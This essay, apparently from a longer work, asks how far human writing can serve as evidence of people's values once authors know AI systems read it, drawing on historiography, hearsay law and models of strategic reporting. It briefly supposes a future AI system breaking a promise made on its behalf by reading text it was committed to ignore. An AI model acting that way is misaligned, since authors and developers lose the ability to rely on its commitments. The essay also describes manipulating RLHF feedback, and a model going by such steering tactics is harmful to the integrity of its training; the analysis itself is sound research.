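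### Witnesses in spite of themselves

The French historian Marc Bloch, in a book about the historian's craft written in 1941 and 1942, distinguished documents meant to inform readers about events, such as Herodotus's history, from documents with other purposes. For example, a medieval monastery carefully kept a papal exemption only so that it could use it against an interfering bishop. Bloch called the people behind this second kind of document witnesses in spite of themselves, and wrote that historians had come to trust them more and more.

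He didn't claim that these witnesses were more honest. Forged papal documents are common, and merchants lied in business letters, but the forgers and merchants weren't trying to deceive historians. A merchant might have overstated the quality of his wool to a buyer, but he had no reason to mislead anyone about whether he worked on Sundays. A historian can doubt everything he wrote about the wool and still learn from the dates on his letters which days he worked.

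Bloch also thought that historians who relied on deliberate accounts would inherit their writers' blind spots. Medieval chroniclers wrote far more about barons' wars than about religious life, and they seldom mentioned the movement of towns towards self-government. Someone who learned about medieval values only from chronicles would mostly learn what chroniclers found interesting. Essays about values have the same weakness, because people write about the values they think deserve an essay.

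In *Principles of History*, the nineteenth-century German historian Johann Gustav Droysen separated remains, such as roads, customs and bundles of bills, from accounts people composed so that others would remember. German historians now call such accounts tradition. Universität Rostock's *Quellen*, a guide for history students, describes remains as involuntarily objective because any slant in them concerns only the immediate business. But remains served a passing purpose and seldom explain how one event led to another. Droysen thought historians could establish even tiny facts from remains with certainty, but only as "accidental and scattered fragments".

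The same text can count as either remains or tradition. The Rostock guide classifies private letters as remains but collections of letters as tradition, because somebody chose what went into the collection. A text's value as evidence also depends on the question being asked. Bloch thought that at least three-quarters of early medieval saints' lives were useless as evidence about the saints, but invaluable as evidence of how people lived and thought at the time of writing.

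By-product text can also contain statements that are there for show, because a practical purpose protects only the parts of a text that serve it. Bloch mentions countless charters in which a lord declares that he is freeing a serf out of pure charity, although historians also have the bill for the serf's freedom. Such a charter is good evidence that the serf went free, but no evidence of the lord's generosity.

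Other people may also have shaped the words. Universität Zürich lists court records among remains, but Bloch warned that clerks correct witnesses' grammar and remove words they consider vulgar. Officials sometimes go further. Before a political trial in 1834, the French minister Adolphe Thiers asked a prefect for documents and told him they should establish that a vast conspiracy existed across France.

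### Confessions, debts and railway accidents

Courts have a similar problem when someone offers a statement made elsewhere as proof of what it asserts. American courts normally exclude such statements, called hearsay, largely because the other side can't question the person who made them. One exception is for statements against interest. Under *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit an unavailable person's statement if it was so damaging to her money, legal claims or freedom that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. If a man writes to his brother that he still owes a neighbour $5,000 and then dies, the neighbour may be able to use the letter as evidence. A report from New Jersey Courts gives the usual reasoning that people don't make statements that harm themselves unless they think they are true.

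Tague (1981), in *Perils of the Rulemaking Process*, argued that testing this assumption in a criminal case involves at least six questions. One is whether to judge a statement damaging by its plain words, its effect in court or the speaker's motives, which can give different answers. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, quoted an official warning that a prisoner who admits guilt and names an accomplice may be trying to curry favour with the authorities. He may therefore expect to gain from a statement whose plain words incriminate him.

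A court can tell when a statement is against the speaker's interest because nearly everybody wants to keep their money and stay out of prison. A reader trying to find out what people value can't use the same test without already knowing something about their values. Suppose a man admits online that he works too hard and neglects his friends. The admission is against his interest if he values friendship, but it serves his interest if he mainly wants clients to think him diligent.

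American courts also admit routine business records. Someone who knew about the event, or someone that person told, must have made the record at about the time of the event, and the business must have made such records as a regular practice. A company that records its own stock or debts incorrectly loses money, and its clerks usually make their entries before any dispute arises.

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a case about a collision at a railway crossing, showed the limits of this exception. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway official. After he died, the railway tried to use the statement at trial, arguing that it took such statements routinely. The Supreme Court refused because the statement's main use was in litigation, not in running trains. By the same reasoning, if companies started publishing monthly reports of what their customers value because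 AI systems read them, the reports would be routine but would not be by-product text.

### What worn floor tiles can show

*Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), by Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell and two colleagues, applies similar thinking to social science. Campbell is the psychologist Campbell's law is named after. People who know they are being studied may change their answers, so the book collects measures that don't rely on anyone's cooperation. Its best-known example is the wear on the floor around an exhibit of hatching chicks at a Chicago museum. The museum had to replace the tiles there every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years.

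Visitors weren't trying to impress a psychologist when they wore down the floor tiles. But the wear is evidence of foot traffic, which is only indirect evidence of interest. Visitors may stand at the exhibit for a long time because chicks hatch slowly, or the exhibit may be on the way to the café. The book calls the flaws of such measures "serious" and doesn't propose replacing interviews with them, but recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses.

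The benefit of combining measures depends on how different their weaknesses are. If three measures are equally inaccurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cuts the mean squared error to a third. If half of each measure's error variance comes from a source that all three share, averaging cuts it only to two-thirds. An AI system that compared a woman's diary, essays and social media posts would have three measures, but her wish to look good could affect all of them. It might learn more by comparing her diary with her bank statements.

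Existing records have their own problems. A McGraw Hill guide to research methods distinguishes selective deposit, which affects what people record, from selective survival, which affects what is left for the researcher. It adds that knowing they will be read can still influence what people write, especially in public records. For example, members of a council that publishes its minutes will probably have their frankest discussions before the meeting, where the minutes won't capture them.

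### By-product text

Ledgers are probably the best protected kind of new text, because an error in a ledger causes trouble for the person who keeps it. The main exceptions are ledgers that someone else will use. A shopkeeper who fears the tax inspector may leave out cash sales, and one who wants to sell the shop may invent some.

A ledger shows what people chose when they had to give up something else, so it is good evidence of the values that govern their choices. It is much less useful for things people value but don't buy or sell, and it gives more weight to people with money. For example, a widow who never bought a safe may care about privacy more than anyone who did.

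Contracts are useful evidence because at least two people with different interests agreed to the wording. But they mostly cover problems the parties expected, and a privacy clause may have come from a template that neither of them read. An earlier draft in which one side deleted the clause and the other restored it would be much better evidence that someone cared about it.

People exaggerate in complaints because they want a remedy. A tenant who writes to her landlord that noise through the walls has kept her awake for a month is probably exaggerating how little she has slept. She has less reason to invent the noise, since a landlord who believed her would fix the walls instead of what bothers her. Complaints are therefore better evidence of what people care about than of how much they care. They are also one-sided because people rarely complain about things they already have, so a contented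 village might produce hundreds of letters about potholes and none about friendship.

Complaints can even reveal values that the people complaining could not have named. Bloch thought that farm labourers in northern France just before the Revolution felt as much solidarity as any modern worker who talks about class consciousness. He found traces of that solidarity in their petitions and in some of the lists of grievances that communities drew up for the king in 1789. Nobody could have learned this by asking the labourers about class consciousness, because the term didn't exist yet.

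### Private letters and diaries

Some lies are hard to tell in a letter to a sister, because the sister knows the writer and may have been at the dinner the letter describes. The writer usually also wants to be understood. But she may want to borrow money or avoid a quarrel, and anyone using the letter as evidence has to know the relationship to judge what the writer would leave out. A diary has no such recipient, though its author may still be making excuses to herself.

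Private letters and confessions are the best source for what ledgers omit, such as regrets, mixed motives and hopes of becoming a different person. Bloch thought historians would never understand the minds of eleventh-century Europeans as well as those of Voltaire's contemporaries, because they have no such texts from the earlier period. Someone estimating coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which depends on what people wish they were, would need these texts even more than a historian does.

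An AI system should seldom have access to private letters and diaries, however. Bloch joked that a historian who reads the letters of medieval merchants from Lucca commits an indiscretion that modern merchants would condemn. If people donate their diaries instead, the collection leaves out most of those who value privacy. If a system reads diaries without permission and people find out, they will write later ones with the system in mind as a reader.

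### Statements that cost the author something

Suppose it costs $50 to lodge a formal objection to a surveillance camera. The chance of getting the camera removed is worth $60 to a woman who values privacy and $5 to a man who does not, so only she objects. An AI system then starts counting objections, and the man, who sells curtains, would like it to conclude that people want privacy. If adding one objection to the count is worth $20 to him, objecting is worth $25 and he still won't pay. He will pay only if adding to the count is worth more than $45 to him.

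The $50 cost therefore protects the evidence only as far as it exceeds what the act is worth to someone who doesn't hold the value. An expensive gala ticket is poor evidence of concern for the charity if people would pay nearly as much for the dinner.

Paying to make a statement can show how strongly a person feels, but only as a minimum. The woman's objection shows that removing the camera was worth at least $50 to her, but she would have written the same objection if it had been worth $6,000. A rich neighbour might pay the fee without much thought, while a poor one who cares more might be unable to. The burdens of time and embarrassment also vary between people, and they are harder for a reader to observe.

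### Statements that others can check

Courts rely heavily on the other side to find errors. According to the legislative notes on *Rule 804*, anyone who wanted to use a catch-all exception for hearsay had to give the opposing party enough notice to contest the statement. Opponents sometimes scrutinize text from planning inquiries and public consultations in a similar way. If a trawler owner writes that a new quota would cut his income by a third, conservationists can check the claim against his recorded catches.

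Opponents at an inquiry can't check a witness's claim that he loves the sea. They mostly keep witnesses honest about facts, including what the witnesses stand to lose, and a reader has to infer values from those facts. This check also depends on having opponents with time and money. A claim that nobody contested may be true, or the people it harmed may never have heard of the inquiry. Nobody will challenge an assumption that every side shares, such as that fish don't suffer.

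### Long records for different audiences

A woman who defends her colleagues' privacy to her employer, her union and her sister over fifteen years probably cares about it. Her employer might have rewarded her for saying the opposite, so a wish to please can't easily explain what she said to all three. Keeping up a pretence for that long would also be tiring.

But people may have good reasons to write differently for different audiences. A man who never mentions his faith at work may be tactful or frightened, and a reader that required consistency would underrate how much faith matters to him. It would also favour stubborn people over those who change their minds for good reasons. Most people don't leave a long record, and linking the texts of someone who does may require identifying her against her will.

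Droysen wrote that we perceive only single acts and words of another person, and can never prove that we have understood him entirely. Even a long record is weak evidence of values that someone adopted recently or has never had occasion to act on, though it is good evidence of values that have guided that person steadily.

### Old text

People who didn't know their text would be used to measure human values couldn't have written it to influence the measurement. But they still adapted their writing to the readers they expected, which can mislead us for reasons unrelated to AI. People wrote letters differently when they expected them to be read aloud to the family, and statesmen drafted letters for posterity. Subjects of a king who imprisoned his critics did not put their complaints on paper, so the lack of written complaints is not evidence that they were content.

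Which texts survive can matter more than anything their writers did. Suppose that merchants and servants in a town wrote equally many letters, but merchants' families kept one in ten and servants' families one in a thousand. Servants would then have written about 1% of the surviving letters. Knowing who wrote each letter would let a reader correct for this imbalance, but there may be only a handful of servants' letters to work with.

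A bigger problem is that values change. Suppose support for some right has risen from 20% in 1850 to 80% now, and strategic writing makes present-day support look like 90%. An estimate of today's support based on modern text would be off by 10 points, while one based on letters from 1850 would be off by 60, even if the letters were honest. Old text is most useful for values that have changed slowly, perhaps including grief for a dead child. CEV concerns people alive now, so it can use the letters of the dead only as indirect evidence.

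### Where would a cutoff fall?

There is no clear date before which all text was natural. Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004, and Russell told Quanta in 2015 that machines could learn values from books and the web. From November 2022, ChatGPT made it obvious to a much larger public that AI systems learn from what people write. In January 2025, Cowen publicly urged people to write for AI.

No single cutoff date suits every author, though late 2022 is the natural choice. An AI researcher writing about human values in 2010 may well have wondered whether a machine would read her work, while most people who post a recipe in 2026 probably still don't think of it as evidence of what they value. Awareness also varies by subject, and probably came first to people writing about AI. Someone studying friendship would lose a lot of good evidence by excluding everything after 2022, while someone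 studying AI regulation might need a much earlier cutoff.

A date is useful only if the reader can trust it. Bloch described how historians check the date on a medieval charter against its handwriting, its Latin and the institutions it mentions. A web page has no handwriting, and its owner can put any date on it or quietly rewrite a post from 2014. The best check is a copy that somebody else made at the time. The Internet Archive has been saving web pages since 1996, and developers keep their old datasets. A post dated 2014 that appears in no copy made before 2026 may be genuine, but a careful reader would treat it as new.

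### Text that no person wrote

Another reason to choose a cutoff in late 2022 is that it would exclude most AI-written text. A blog post about privacy written by a model may reflect the model's instructions, its training or the habits of the genre. The post is evidence of a person's values only to the extent that somebody chose what it would express.

Suppose 40% of human-written posts about cameras call for stricter rules, but only 10% of AI-written posts do. If models write 30% of all posts, only 31% of the total will call for stricter rules, and a reader may conclude that people have grown less worried. A good detector would largely solve this. If it flagged 97% of the AI-written posts and hardly any human ones, as one detection model did in tests by Desai and colleagues, removing the flagged posts would raise the figure to 39.6%.

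Text that combines a person's words with a model's is harder to deal with. A woman may ask a model to turn her angry notes into a polite letter, which she then approves and sends. The letter expresses her complaint but not how angry she was, so a reader would be wrong to discard it or to treat its mild wording as hers.

In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern mentions a view that text collected from the web became better training material after ChatGPT appeared, because models write better than most people. He expects developers to eventually reject pages that show signs of AI writing, since they can generate fresher text themselves. Editing by a model can improve a page as training material but weaken it as evidence of human values, because the spelling mistakes, digressions and odd complaints it removes may be what showed that a particular person cared.

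### Comparing the kinds

The table lists the kinds of text roughly in order of how much of their value as evidence they would keep if authors knew that an AI system relied on that kind of text, starting with those that would keep the most.

| Kind of text | What protects it | What still distorts it | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from before awareness | Authors could not adapt to AI readers | Reputation, censorship, posterity, selective survival | Values that change slowly | Values formed since |
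| By-product text | Errors cause practical trouble | Tax, lawsuits, templates, unequal wealth | Choices between things people want | Aspirations, values nobody trades |
| Long records for different audiences | Years of effort, readers who want different things | Tact, fear, stubbornness | Steady commitments | Recent changes of mind |
| Statements that opponents can check | Somebody gains by exposing an error | Weak opponents, shared assumptions | What people stand to gain or lose | Feelings |
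| Costly statements | Insincere authors may not find them worthwhile | Wealth, hidden rewards | A minimum strength of feeling | How far feeling exceeds the minimum |
| Private letters and diaries | A small audience that knows the author | Politeness, self-deception, selective donation | Regrets, mixed motives, aspirations | How common a value is |

This ranking is a judgment, and it would change with the circumstances. For example, a ledger that only its owner has seen is weaker evidence than a letter that three cousins remember receiving. A text can also be hard to fake but irrelevant, like the letters from 1850.

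### When trusted text becomes worth faking

Medieval courts and rulers gave great weight to charters, so people forged them. Bloch described an epidemic of forgery from the eighth to the twelfth century. Most forgers wanted something practical, such as a disputed field for their church or protection for monks against a bishop, and people of undoubted piety helped them. Charters began as by-product text, but once they could settle disputes about land, people had a reason to write them to win those disputes.

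The same process occurs with confessions in law. When courts believe a confession because it harms the person who makes it, a prisoner can use one to make his accusation against somebody else more credible. A man who is dying or already serving a life sentence risks little by confessing to a friend's crime. Courts have responded with stricter requirements. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided that the hearsay exception for such confessions covers only the parts that incriminate the speaker, not what he says about others. In criminal cases, the Federal Rules of Evidence also require supporting circumstances. The committee that drafted a recent amendment wants judges to consider when and how spontaneously a person confessed, what he may have hoped to gain, and whether other evidence puts him near the crime.

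Too much suspicion also causes errors. The committee's note mentions *Donnelly v. United States* (1913), in which the court excluded another man's confession even though independent evidence supported it and it would have helped clear the defendant.

A confession in a corpus might read, "I made good money installing cameras, and I'm ashamed of it." Suppose 4% of people who oppose cameras would naturally write something like this, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 20, twice that of the furious diary entry. Then authors learn that the system gives extra weight to such admissions, and some write one whether or not it is true.

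| Share of each group that writes it regardless | Ratio for the confession | Ratio for the furious diary entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The confession is much stronger evidence at first, but becomes the weaker evidence once 1% of each group fakes it. Like the diary entry, it was convincing because insincere ones were rare, so a few fakes are enough to ruin its value as evidence. So the kinds of statement a careful reader trusts most may lose their value fastest once authors learn which ones they are.

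The reader could look for details that support the confession, such as an old invoice for cameras, but authors would then supply invoices too. The nineteenth-century forger Vrain-Lucas did this with letters he sold in which Pascal appeared to have discovered gravitation before Newton. When an English scholar objected that the letters relied on astronomical measurements made after Pascal's death, Vrain-Lucas produced letters in which Galileo supplied the figures. The scholar pointed out that Galileo had been blind by then, so Vrain-Lucas produced another letter as evidence that Galileo had lost his sight later than everyone thought. Vrain-Lucas had to make each forgery by hand, whereas an author with a language model could produce the whole correspondence in an afternoon.

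Signs of effort can lose their value as evidence for the same reason. Gwern's essay recommends strict verse partly as evidence that a text isn't the disposable output of a cheap model. That advice dates from 2024, and strict verse becomes weaker evidence as cheap models get better at writing it.

Some text is harder to manipulate because part of the record is outside the author's control. A campaigner can write fifteen years of backdated emails tonight, but she can't put them in the inboxes of people who would have received them in 2011. A letter that a library catalogued in 1900 is safer still. Forgers can claim to have discovered new letters, and campaigners can pay to digitise the ones that suit them, but neither can change the copies other people already hold.

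By-product text resists manipulation when faking it requires a real sacrifice. To add a false sale to the records of both a shop and a bank, somebody has to move real money. Two friends can get around this by paying each other $50 for locks neither wants, so records are more trustworthy when the parties are strangers with opposing interests. The objection to the camera was safe from faking only while it was worth less than $45 to the man who sells curtains. A company that could gain millions from an AI system's conclusion might pay the fee for a thousand people.

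A record's age is a defence mainly against authors in a hurry. An organisation that starts a false but consistent record today will have ten years of it by 2036, with genuine dates and copies in other people's archives. An industry might go to this trouble, though few diarists would.

Aspirations have little of this protection. The two donors who each give 2% of their income would have identical bank records. To learn which of them wants to give more, the reader has to rely on letters, diaries and conversation, where either donor can claim to want this without giving more.

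## Can the rules of reading reduce the reason to distort?

A reader can't stop either donor from claiming that he wants to give more, but it can decide how much such a claim affects its conclusions. Authors distort what they write because doing so influences those conclusions. If the reader responded less to the text, authors would have less reason to distort it, and the text might become accurate enough to make up for the information lost by giving it less weight.

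### A promise to underuse the evidence

A committed reader fixes its reading rule in advance and keeps to it, even when another rule would fit the resulting text better. Frankel and Kartik used the model of pushing described earlier to prove that such a reader should give text some weight, but less than the adjusting reader does.

At stakes of 1, the adjusting reader settles on a weight of 0.68, which is the best weight for the text that authors then write. A slightly different weight would use that text almost as well, so lowering the weight by 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 to the reader's error. But authors also push a little less, and the better text reduces the error by about 0.0064. Further reductions help less and less, and at 0.59 they stop helping.

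| Stakes | Adjusting reader's weight | Committed reader's weight | Adjusting reader's error | Committed reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The error falls by less than a tenth in every row. A lower weight also makes the reader neglect real differences between authors, and the error this adds soon equals the error that reduced pushing removes. Frankel and Kartik show that when values and the inclination to push are unrelated, the committed reader's weight never falls below about 79% of the adjusting reader's, however high the stakes. Authors benefit more than the reader, since the effort they waste on distortion falls by about a quarter at stakes of 1 and by a third at stakes of 3.

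The gain from committing to a rule can be much larger if the people who care most also understate how much they care by the most. Their understatement makes everyone's texts look alike. An adjusting reader then reads more into the small differences that remain, which gives people more reason to hide them. With a correlation of −0.99 between values and the inclination to push, and stakes of 0.26, the adjusting reader's error is about 0.69 and the committed reader's is about 0.01. Such a strong correlation is unlikely, but the example shows that a reader who gives small differences more weight can make the texts less informative.

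Frankel and Kartik's advice reverses if the reader mainly wants to know how inclined people are to push. This could matter for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since people may push harder because they feel strongly. Suppose the reader wants to estimate a mixture of an author's value and her inclination to push. If the inclination makes up more than about 38% of the mixture, then at stakes of 1 the reader should give text more weight than the adjusting reader does.

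### Ignoring text after a declared date

A developer could go further and declare that its system will ignore everything written after a certain date. Authors would then gain nothing by distorting new text, but the system would have to infer what people value now from what they valued before then.

Suppose old text reveals exactly what each person valued when she wrote it. At stakes of 1, a cutoff produces less error than the committed reader only if the correlation between people's past and present values is above 0.84. At stakes of 3, a correlation above 0.67 is enough. A cutoff therefore suits subjects on which authors have a lot to gain and people seldom change their minds, and a developer could declare one for those subjects alone.

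The cutoff date has to be in the past when the developer announces it. If a developer said in March that its system would stop reading in December, campaigners would write as much as they could before then. A moving cutoff, such as ignoring the latest ten years, would only delay their reward.

### Counting people instead of documents

In the earlier example about a fishing quota, 50 campaigners made up 0.5% of the authors but wrote a third of the posts. If the reader counts each author once, the campaigners' share of the total falls to 0.5%. An author's further posts can still help the reader understand her, but they don't give her a larger share.

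Limiting the influence of each document isn't enough. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a system in which users rate AI agents and each agent's score is its average rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Limiting the size of each rating would prevent this, but a few extra ratings at the maximum could still lift most agents above a high threshold.

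To count people, the reader has to know who wrote what, or someone with a thousand accounts will count as a thousand people. But identifying authors puts anonymous ones at risk. The reader may also want to correct for groups that write little. If farmers are 10% of the population but 1% of the authors, the reader could count each farmer ten times. But campaigners would then gain most by posing as farmers.

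Counting each person only once doesn't stop people from exaggerating. Suppose five residents want fishing quotas of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tonnes, and the reader takes the average, 30. If the resident who wants 50 says 150, the average becomes 50. If the reader takes the median instead, the result is 30 whether she says 50 or 150, and nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone prefers a quota closer to their own ideal. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, which CEV is supposed to take into account.

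Exaggeration is harder to prevent when people care about several things. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who compare a language model's answers and may misreport their preferences to steer its training. One of its examples has two people, and we can imagine that the first cares only about privacy and the second only about convenience. Option A provides 0.5 units of each, while option B provides 0.75 units of privacy and no convenience. If both people are honest, the system chooses A, which has a total value of 1. If the first person pretends to dislike convenience as much as she likes privacy, A seems to be worth only 0.5 in total, so the system chooses B. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other person gets nothing.

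Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one person who lies can make the outcome of an existing training method almost as bad as possible. With 100 people, any method that removes every reward for lying may also do badly, achieving only 1% of the possible benefit in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either let one fixed person decide or choose between two fixed options.

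As a compromise, they propose a method that takes the median for each feature separately and allows cautiously for uncertainty about what people reported. Some reward for lying may remain, but its upper limit halves if each person compares four times as many answers. The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others, and that each person makes enough comparisons on everything that matters. Most authors in a corpus will never mention fishing, for example, because they choose their own subjects, whereas a developer can choose which comparisons to request.

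### Secret and random rules

A low weight can't discourage authors from distorting their texts if it is secret, because they respond to the weight they imagine. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, notes that secrecy may improve accuracy if it lowers everyone's expected reward equally, but may reduce accuracy if people form different beliefs about the rule.

Suppose all authors are equally inclined to push and the stakes are 1. If they know the reader's weight, they all push by the same amount and the reader can subtract it. If the rule is secret, half might guess that the weight is 1 and push by 1, while the other half assume no machine is reading and write naturally. Any straight-line rule would then leave the reader with an error of at least 0.20, so secrecy would have turned a harmless shift into a loss of evidence. Secrecy also favours people who know someone at the company.

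A developer could instead announce that it will choose the weight at random, for example with equal chances of 0.39 and 0.79. Authors who care only about the average effect would distort their writing exactly as much as they would for a fixed weight of 0.59. The randomness would raise the reader's error from 0.29 to 0.34, which is worse than the adjusting reader's error. Ball proves a similar result for scores that combine several features, but mentions that random weights could discourage authors who dislike risk. Frankel and Kartik cite work that favours randomness when the decision is yes or no.

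### Several indicators, including conduct

A reader that draws on diaries, petitions and purchase records has to decide how much weight to give each. In Ball's model, a scorer combines several features of a person into one score, and someone else sees only that score and makes the decision. The scorer should underweight some features to discourage people from distorting them, and overweight others to keep the score right on average. It should underweight features that would be especially accurate if nobody distorted them, and features that some people can distort much more easily than others.

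In one of Ball's examples, two features are equally accurate in their natural state, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much. His formulas give weights of about 0.35 and 0.27. A decision-maker who could see both features would prefer 0.33 and 0.29, but one who sees only the score can't work out either feature. Ball's weights reduce the error by less than 1%.

Ball also describes a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for manipulation did better than one trained without considering it. This supports taking authors' responses into account, but the second rule is something like a naive reader, so the experiment doesn't show how much a committed reader gains over an adjusting one.

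Adding an indicator that is hard to distort can help more. Suppose an adjusting reader also knows how often people refuse to give shops their telephone numbers, and that this reflects their concern for privacy with an error of 1. This indicator alone would leave the reader with an error of 0.5. Combined with text at stakes of 1, it lowers the weight on text from 0.68 to 0.59 and the reader's error from 0.32 to 0.21. If authors still distorted the text as much as before, the error would be 0.24. Checking text against conduct therefore adds evidence and also makes the text more reliable, because authors distort it less when the reader gives it less weight.

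However, this check requires monitoring what people buy, which is what the people most concerned about privacy object to. It also works against anyone who lacks the money or resolve to live by her values. Once refusals count, some people will refuse for show, but they will still have to refuse, while someone who only writes that she refused might not have done so.

### Paying for honest answers

Developers could also ask people directly and pay them in a way that rewards honesty. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what percentage of others will give each answer. An answer's score is

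$$\log \frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive for answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether they would mind a sister reading their letters. Those who would mind predict that 50% will say yes, while those who wouldn't mind predict 20%. A woman who would mind expects the average prediction to be below her own 50%, because she knows that other people think the feeling is rarer. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, so she expects to score higher by answering truthfully. A man who wouldn't mind expects the average prediction for "yes" to be above his own 20%, so he expects to score higher with "no". Neither has to believe that most people agree with them.

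In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so any claim to recognise them was false. In the first experiment, with 133 participants, the researchers paid $25 to the top-scoring third of the truth-serum group. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group, even when its members also received ten cents for every item they said they recognised. Both groups recognised about the same number of real items. In another experiment, people became more truthful during the survey although nobody had explained the scoring to them.

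Weaver and Prelec admit that real data are unlikely to satisfy the method's assumptions. People's predictions have to depend on their own opinions in a particular way, and they have to believe that others are answering honestly. The temptation to lie in the first experiment was also small. Claiming to recognise all 24 invented items would have earned a participant $2.40, much less than the $25 prize for a high score, but a fishing company could gain far more than $25 by influencing a quota.

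An organised campaign might even benefit from the scoring. Suppose people correctly predict that 40% want a lower quota, and a campaign secretly persuades another 20% to claim they do. The answer is then much more common than predicted, so the method rewards those who lied. The method also needs a fixed question and a prediction from each person, which a diary doesn't contain, so it could add to a corpus but couldn't be used to read one.

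### Would the reader keep its promise?

Once authors have written their texts, a committed reader can improve its accuracy by breaking its promise. At stakes of 1, the promised weight is 0.59, but the best weight for the text it has received is 0.74. Switching would reduce its error from 0.29 to 0.26, slightly more than it gained by making the promise. If authors expect the reader to switch, they will distort their texts more from the start, and the advantage of commitment will disappear.

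A cutoff gives the reader a much bigger temptation to break its promise. If authors believed that the reader would ignore their new text, they would write naturally, and the reader could learn exactly what they value from it. For an author who left no old text, breaking the promise and using the new text would reduce the reader's error from 1 to 0. The reader gains more from breaking a promise that does more to improve what people write.

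A developer that reads new text every year has a reason to keep its word. If it used the higher weight once and authors never trusted it again, its error would be about 0.03 lower that year and about 0.03 higher in every later year. But authors can't see the weight, so they might never find out. And an AI system that estimated everyone's values once, then acted on the result, would not have this reason to keep its word, because it would read no later texts.

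Developers can publish a reading rule now, but authors also have to trust the developers' successors and AI systems that don't yet exist. A future system that cared about human values might decide that it could serve people better by using everything they had written. It would be right if nobody were going to write any more. Developers could train the system to keep promises made on its behalf, but authors writing today can't check whether that training will succeed.

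A law might be more credible than a company's promise if auditors could enforce it. Auditors could alter a few texts and measure how much the system's conclusions changed, although a developer might use a different system in private. Deleting new text would be safer than promising not to read it. Deletion could work for donated diaries, but anyone can keep a copy of a public web page.

Ball's model suggests another safeguard, in which an independent body reads the texts and gives the developer only a combined score, so that the developer can't undo the weighting. This could work for donated diaries but not for posts that the developer can read itself. The body would have to combine at least two indicators, because a linear score based on only one would reveal that indicator completely.

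Competition between developers makes restraint harder. If ten developers read the same posts and one gives them less weight, authors hardly change what they write, but that developer's system becomes less accurate. For this reason, Frankel and Kartik expect competing readers to end up with the adjusting reader's rule, and they suggest that government intervention could improve accuracy. The developers would probably need either a shared rule or a law that applied to all of them.

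Even a promise that every developer keeps is useless if authors don't hear about it. Suppose the stakes are 1 and authors keep pushing as if the weight were 0.68. A reader that uses the promised weight of 0.59 will have an error of 0.33, slightly worse than if there had been no promise. Most people who post online don't read developers' technical policies. Campaigners probably would, so an announcement might reach the authors who push hardest.

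### People without a record

A lower weight pulls the reader's estimates towards the average. If an honest woman's concern for privacy is 2 points above average, the reader places her only 1.2 points above average with a weight of 0.59, and only 0.7 points above with a weight of 0.33. The reader underestimates her concern because other people exaggerate theirs, and the more unusual her values are, the larger the error.

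The discount is especially unfair if the reader applies it only to new text. A man with the same concern who wrote about it in 2010 might get his full 2 points, while the woman gets 1.2 because she first went online in 2026. A cutoff would exclude her completely, along with everyone born too late to have written before it and people such as Gwern's farmer, who writes in a language that hardly exists online.

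These omissions can do as much damage as strategic writing. Suppose a fifth of a country has no old text, and 90% of this group opposes a new dam, compared with 40% of everyone else. Half of the country opposes the dam, but a reader that ignores text written after a cutoff date would put opposition at 40%. If strategic writing would have moved the estimate by less than ten points, the cutoff has made the estimate less accurate.

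A developer could make an exception for people who are missing from the old record, or send interviewers to ask them about the dam. But those people would know why somebody was asking, and the dam's builders would have a reason to reach them first. The developer would have to accept some distortion in their answers, since the alternative is to decide about the dam without hearing from them.
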